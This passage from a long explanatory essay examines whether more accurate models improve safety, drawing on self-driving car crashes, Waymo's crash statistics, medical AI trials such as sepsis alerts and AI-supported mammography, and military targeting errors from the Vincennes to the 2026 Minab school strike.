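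The operator had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. For 34% of the time the car was moving on the night of the accident, she was looking down to where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management, and it had moved to a single operator per car.

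A more accurate model would probably have saved the woman, and so would an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking system. Either of those two could also have helped with errors that nobody had anticipated. After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This fix makes the car safer even if the model mislabels objects as often as before.

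### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

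General Motors commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another collision. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise designed the maneuver to enhance safety. Like the rule that froze the controls of the chemical reactor in Leveson's survey, pulling over suited most situations but was disastrous in this one.

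Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the first impact in several ways, but its software did not recognize that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and then lost track of her. In both accounts, the dragging was a separate event. Better perception might have prevented it, but a rule requiring the car to wait for a remote worker's approval before moving after hitting a pedestrian would have prevented it too. Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team worked it out only early the next morning, and the company then failed to tell regulators promptly.

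### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the strongest evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower.

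The estimate for human drivers comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets but not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where it drives most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
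|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle rear-ending another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Serious crashes are much rarer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, so the interval is wider, about 85% to 99%.

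The estimate for human drivers could be wrong in ways that a confidence interval does not cover. The comparison may also be biased because Waymo's cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' driverless cars. Among comparable crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%.

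A rough calculation can account for both doubts. If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, their injury rate might have been about 1.6 times as high (0.44/0.28). If we also drop the adjustment for unreported human crashes, the reduction is still about 59%. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data,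 the rate was 4% higher. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, Waymo did not drive on freeways without a human driver during this period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there.

### What the crash rate measures

Critics of Leveson could fairly point to this record. Waymo's cars depend on trained models that nobody can fully specify, yet the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Much of the difference probably comes from making fewer driving errors, such as missing a pedestrian or misjudging a gap.

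But a crash rate measures the whole system, which includes the models, the brakes, the maps, the staff who answer the cars' requests for help, and Waymo's decisions about where to operate. It is therefore much better evidence of safety than a model's test score, but it doesn't show how much any one part contributed. The rate might also change if another company put the same models in different cars, or if Waymo took its cars to a city with heavy snow.

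A driverless car's safety also depends on other drivers. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, the insurance institute found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. Waymo might reduce these crashes further by braking more gently, but even a perfect model could not prevent every crash caused by a distracted driver behind the car.

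Waymo's record also isn't evidence that its competitors' cars are safe. Federal rules require companies to report driverless crashes but not the miles driven. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that only Waymo, their employer, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

### How many miles for deaths?

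Injuries are common enough for Waymo to compare, but deaths are much rarer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the standard formula for failure-free testing to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

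without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies released them.

Scanlon and colleagues give a newer national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which lowers the required distance from 275 million miles to about 250 million. Waymo has now driven farther than that, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death, even one caused by another driver, would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. The national rate is a poor standard for city taxis because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

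The formula also assumes the failure rate stays constant, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. Suppose an update doubled the injury rate for the next 10 million miles. There would be about seven more crashes than at the old rate, but the rate over all miles would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million.

### Hazards that rarely end in a crash

An average crash rate can also hide a dangerous flaw. Suppose driverless cars sometimes pass a school bus that has stopped to let children off. If a child steps out in front of the car in one of every 10,000 such passes, the fleet could pass stopped buses 1,000 times and probably hurt nobody. Its crash rate would then stay the same, even though every car with the same software would have the flaw.

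Retraining the model could fail to make a driverless car safer if the danger lies elsewhere, such as in a rule about when to yield. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always solved Waymo's problems.

Other hazards appear only when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a remote worker for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. That is 100 requests an hour, and ten workers can easily answer them. Then a power cut turns off the city's traffic lights, and each car asks for help every six minutes. The workers now face 10,000 requests an hour but can answer only 600. Each car may be right to wait, but together the waiting cars could block ambulances. Yet waiting for a human would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, so engineers have to decide when a car should wait and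 how many requests the staff should be able to handle.

Waymo's comparison would miss much of the resulting harm. It counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but not those in which nothing touches the Waymo car, even if it may have contributed. Waymo leaves these out because police data on human drivers also omit such vehicles. This makes the comparison fairer, but neither figure would count the harm when a driver swerves around a stalled taxi and hits someone else, or when a patient dies because an ambulance is late.

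Investigators can learn more from a single collision than its effect on the average would suggest. In January 2026, the federal highway safety regulator opened an evaluation of a collision in which a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, and the NTSB is also investigating it. The student reported only minor injuries, but investigators can ask whether a slightly different speed or position would have made the collision fatal.

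### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks developers for a safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life, including maintenance, remote support and the behavior of people nearby. Its scope is broader than that of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. UL 4600 lists many hazards and design problems for developers to consider and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

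It also asks them to choose "safety performance indicators", measurements that test the safety case's assumptions once the product is in use. For school buses, an indicator could be the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally. If the safety case assumes that the cars always stop, one violation disproves that assumption, and engineers can act before a child is hurt. For power cuts, the indicator could be how long cars wait for a remote worker.

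Waymo similarly says that comparing its crash record with that of human drivers does not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It decides that through its safety case before releasing a new version, then uses the crash record to check the decision. This is sensible, but the company still decides what risk is reasonable.

A safety case under UL 4600 can also be biased, as the Nimrod's was. Its writers might, for example, choose indicators that make the product look good. Researchers cannot yet tell whether following the standard reduces crashes, because too few companies publish how many miles their cars drive.

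## Does a more accurate medical model make patients safer?

In medicine, researchers can measure a model's accuracy on its own, then randomly assign patients or doctors to use it or not and compare what happens to the patients. Models that do very well on their own often make much less difference in use.

### Patients using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on ten invented medical scenarios. Three doctors agreed on the right response to each scenario, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four others listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one of the listed conditions 94.9% of the time, but they chose the right response only 56.3% of the time.

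The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms. Those who used one of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People in a control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted health websites, chose the right response about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. People then left that condition out of their final answers about half the time. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions people finally listed, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

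Doctors usually get the missing details by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new patients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis. A test that gives the model the full text doesn't measure how well it asks for details.

Bean and colleagues also found that tests without human users did not predict how well people would do with a model's help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model succeeded. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

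The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms better or worse. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, found that GPT-5.5 and two other models answered many questions about breathing problems well but sometimes underestimated the urgency. That study tested the models without patients, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

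### Doctors using a model's advice

Doctors gained little from access to GPT-4 in a trial reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even though they know which symptoms matter. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the gain was so small. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on an image.

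*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a trial with real patients in Kenya. The tool checks the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, and shows a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that it had caught a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found fewer clinical errors with the tool but no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

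Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analyzed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The model cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worth the money, but the trial was too small to confirm one.

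A more accurate model doesn't help the patient when an officer ignores good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified 28% of the time.

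### Following wrong advice

People can also trust a model too much. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

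| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because the table has no column for radiologists working without suggestions. The error rate was also far higher than in real products, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

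In an experiment reported in July 2026, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without it and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on readers' eye movements, reports that they looked at such cases slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

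Experience seems to help. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of healthy scans as normal without false alarms from the AI, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. Training may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a model gave them wrong advice. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when they believed the wrong advice came from a human expert.

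An AI system can cause such errors and still do more good than harm. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers, and readers find 39% of those instead of 71%. Readers then miss 3.2 more cancers per 100. They still find more cancers overall if the system's correct marks raise their detection rate for the other 90 by more than 3.6 percentage points.

A more accurate model could lead to more missed cancers if readers trust it more. With the figures above, the model and the readers both miss 6.1% of cancers. Suppose a new version misses only 8% of cancers, but readers, trusting it more, find just 20% of those. Both would then miss 6.4%. A large enough improvement in the model would still reduce missed cancers. If it missed only 5%, the result would be better than the original 6.1% even if readers found none of the cancers it missed.

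### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one that used AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

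Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the screening method. That method includes the model, the rule for choosing one reader or two, the marks on the images, and any tendency of radiologists to trust the marks too much. The trial's results, like Waymo's crash rate, therefore describe the whole system rather than any one part. They don't show whether the same software would work as well with less experienced radiologists.

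| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, matter because many are aggressive and some were visible on the earlier mammogram. They were 12% less common with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more), but chance could easily explain the difference, since there were only about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers had planned to test whether AI made interval cancers at least 20% more common, and the result narrowly rules that out.

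The higher share of cancers found at screening is only indirect evidence of benefit. This share is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had not changed the number of interval cancers, the share would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, and treating those exposes women to surgery or drugs needlessly. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had unnecessary treatment.

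This is still a very good result, because radiologists did much less reading and found more cancers, with no sign that they missed more of the dangerous ones. In an experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists were also more accurate with AI support.

Whether a newer model would improve on this depends on which cancers it finds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the software used in Sweden gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. The new version improved mainly on cancers that radiologists already found. It could still help in a program like Sweden's, because two radiologists, rather than one, would read more of those mammograms.

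### Do doctors lose their skill?

Doctors who rely on a model may do worse when it is not there. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, software can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, also described by Sánchez, looked at examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mix of patients examined without AI may also have changed. For example, if doctors started using AI for the patients most likely to have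 adenomas, they would find adenomas in fewer of the unassisted examinations even if they had lost no skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

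| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting change in either group. The Norwegian study is better designed because it followed the same doctors through a planned sequence. But it is small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Given both studies, loss of skill is a real possibility, but nobody has firmly established it. Such a loss would matter most when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

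### Accurate about the wrong thing

A model can also predict its target well even when the target is a poor choice. Sánchez describes an American program that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the mistake was in the requirement to predict costs.

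The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model may have had a related flaw. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment can save lives. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. One of the model's inputs was whether a patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they may learn nothing new from an alert based on that order.

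In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed how poorly the model performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

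### Alerts that someone can act on

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found that it performed better than the first version at all four health systems in the study. The table shows the second version's results when each health system sets the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

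| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Patients with sepsis | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were false there than in Oregon because a smaller share of patients had sepsis. Among 10,000 MetroHealth patients, about 180 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them. It would also flag about 4% of the other 9,820, or 393 people. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. If staff get too many false alerts, they may start dismissing them without looking, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P".

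When the new model was right, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. This could allow earlier treatment. But the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model can't help these patients. The study also didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

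In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported that patients with sepsis were less likely to die when clinicians responded promptly to alerts from TREWS, another system. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that TREWS had an AUC of 0.88 in use and that about 27% of its alerts were right, so it was not clearly more accurate than Epic's second version. The lower mortality suggests that a prompt response matters, but it doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives. Clinicians may respond more slowly on an understaffed ward or when a patient's symptoms are confusing, and patients in those situations might be more likely to die anyway.

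A randomized trial in stroke care, also reviewed by Sánchez, gives clearer evidence that getting the output to the right people can speed up treatment. Software at four stroke centers searched brain scans for a blocked artery, which needs urgent treatment, and sent a message to the whole treatment team. Doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner, though the trial was not large enough to show whether patients recovered better. An equally accurate result would have saved no time if the software had put it in a file that a doctor opened the next morning.

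## Why have computer-assisted weapons hit the wrong targets?

Like medical software, computers that help soldiers choose targets are useful only if their output reaches someone who can act on it in time. In 1988 an American warship shot down an airliner, in 2003 American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2026 an American strike hit a school in Iran.

### Iran Air Flight 655

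On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that the Aegis tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside its assigned corridor. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, the crew reported that it was descending.

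The first mistake came soon after takeoff. Aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers a radio query with a code. The airliner sent the code that air traffic control had given it, but an operator on the *Vincennes* also once received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The operator had pointed the query at the airport, which the Iranian military shared, and the equipment did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the F-14 code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. From then on, the crew called the airliner an F-14.

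One of two explanations for the false altitude is that Rogers was given another aircraft's data. Aegis gave every aircraft a track number, and according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 when it matched the airliner with a track from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots.

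General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, blamed stress. One operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending rapidly, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that does not fit. A mix-up over numbers could have started the error, and stress could then have kept the crew from noticing it.

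The error was also hard to notice because the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed. His air defense adviser could have read the altitude on a smaller console but trusted the shouted reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". He still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the defense secretary promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

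The radar was already right, so a more accurate one would not have saved the airliner. It is less clear whether a correct altitude report would have saved it. Crist thought the false report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet.

Rogers also had reasons to expect an attack. After Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS *Stark* in 1987, new rules made clear that commanders did not have to be shot at before they fired. In the month before the disaster, American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners. This could easily make a crew assume that any aircraft it had to challenge was military, even though well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the area each week.

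Better communication might have helped more than better equipment. David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner, but he did not say so because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so the airliner's pilots may not have known the warnings were meant for them. The Navy had sent its ships a timetable that included Flight 655, but the flight left 27 minutes late. A direct line to air traffic controllers could have cleared up the confusion.

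### Patriot in 2003

The *Vincennes* crew erred although their computer was right, but in Kuwait on March 23, 2003 (local time), a Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong. Patriots are ground-based missiles that shoot down other missiles and aircraft. The computer classified a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot and navigator.

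The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake partly to the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The Tornado's IFF also did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The board of inquiry found that a reply would have prevented the shooting, so a more reliable component would have saved the crew.

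Several other problems might also have contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The people who planned the aircraft's route home had not allowed for where the Patriots could fire.

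The battery crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. This crew followed its rules of engagement. The defense minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

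In a second incident, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, killing its pilot. In a third, another American fighter attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot mistakenly fired on two of those flights. That is an error rate of about 0.005%, but 2 of Patriot's 11 targets were friendly. Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, a warning that appeared for every enemy missile and for 1 in 4,600 friendly flights would have been false half the time.

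The board blamed poor IFF, weak links between air defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. It wanted operators to have more control. It also recommended fixing the IFF and giving aircraft safe corridors home, which would protect them even when operators had no time to think.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab, according to Associated Press reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air Force Times reports that UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12.

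The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated the two by 2016. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website.

American planners in this campaign used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. The system used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in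 March whether the software picked the school, and neither account establishes that it did.

Most press accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the people planning the strike never saw the note because the systems involved did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which were built into the platform for developing targets.

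AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that included over-reliance on AI among the causes. The headline in the political newsletter Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI, but the newsletter's own summary also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

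These claims do not all conflict. If Maven correctly displayed an old record, the software did not malfunction, but people may still have relied on it too much. Only the Pentagon's findings could settle this. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that lawmakers called in July for their release, but the Pentagon had still not released its review when Bloomberg described it in September.

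If the press accounts are right, neither a more accurate missile nor a more accurate summary of the old record would have prevented the strike. A model that detected changes in satellite images might have flagged the wall and the play area, but a human analyst had already noticed that the site had changed. The more important failure was that the strike went ahead anyway. Planners could have prevented it with a rule that removes a target from the list if nobody has checked it against recent images.

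### What makes human approval a real check?

Human approval did not prevent the deaths in these three cases, although many people want a human to make the final decision whenever a computer helps to choose a target. Rogers turned the firing key on the *Vincennes*, and the Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado. In the Iran campaign, humans approve all targets, according to officials cited by Newser.

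An officer who approves targets will catch few errors without information that the original recommendation left out. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong because their records are old. A careful officer who reads only those records will approve all ten. An officer who also compares each record with a recent photograph, and notices 80% of the changes, will approve only two of them. Semafor makes the same point about Minab, where reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

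More human involvement does not always prevent these errors. The *Vincennes* had many people between the radar and the captain, Rogers, and they failed to pass the correct altitude on to him. He needed to see the radar's reading directly, whereas the Patriot crew could see their screen but needed a reason to doubt it.

People who approve an attack also need time to use the information. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, about as long as the Patriot crew had. Neither could safely have taken an hour, because a real attacker would have reached them first. When time is this short, much of the checking has to happen beforehand, for example by testing each aircraft's IFF after takeoff, as the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended after the Tornado was lost.

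Planners usually have much more time when the target is a building, since it cannot move. A four-hour check of each of 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours, or about a week for 100 analysts, and they could do most of it before a war began. If one officer instead approved all 1,000 in 24 hours without a break, each would get 86 seconds. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before this war, and that some of the intelligence on targets was years old. Semafor reports that Maven can condense hours or days of planning into minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

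Finally, Leveson's rule for radiotherapy controls applies here too, so it must be easier to stop a doubtful strike than to let it through. A lock is a much stronger safeguard than a warning, which a busy officer can dismiss. The targeting software could refuse to release a target until someone had recorded a check against recent images, and require a senior officer to justify any exception. The images would not reveal a school that looked like a barracks from above, so planners would also need to search public sources such as websites.

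Armed forces could test whether approval works by adding known schools and clinics to the target lists in exercises. If approvers passed 90 of 100 such sites, they would be catching only about a tenth of these errors, and probably less in a real campaign, when they are tired and in a hurry.

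## Can a general-purpose AI model be safe in itself?

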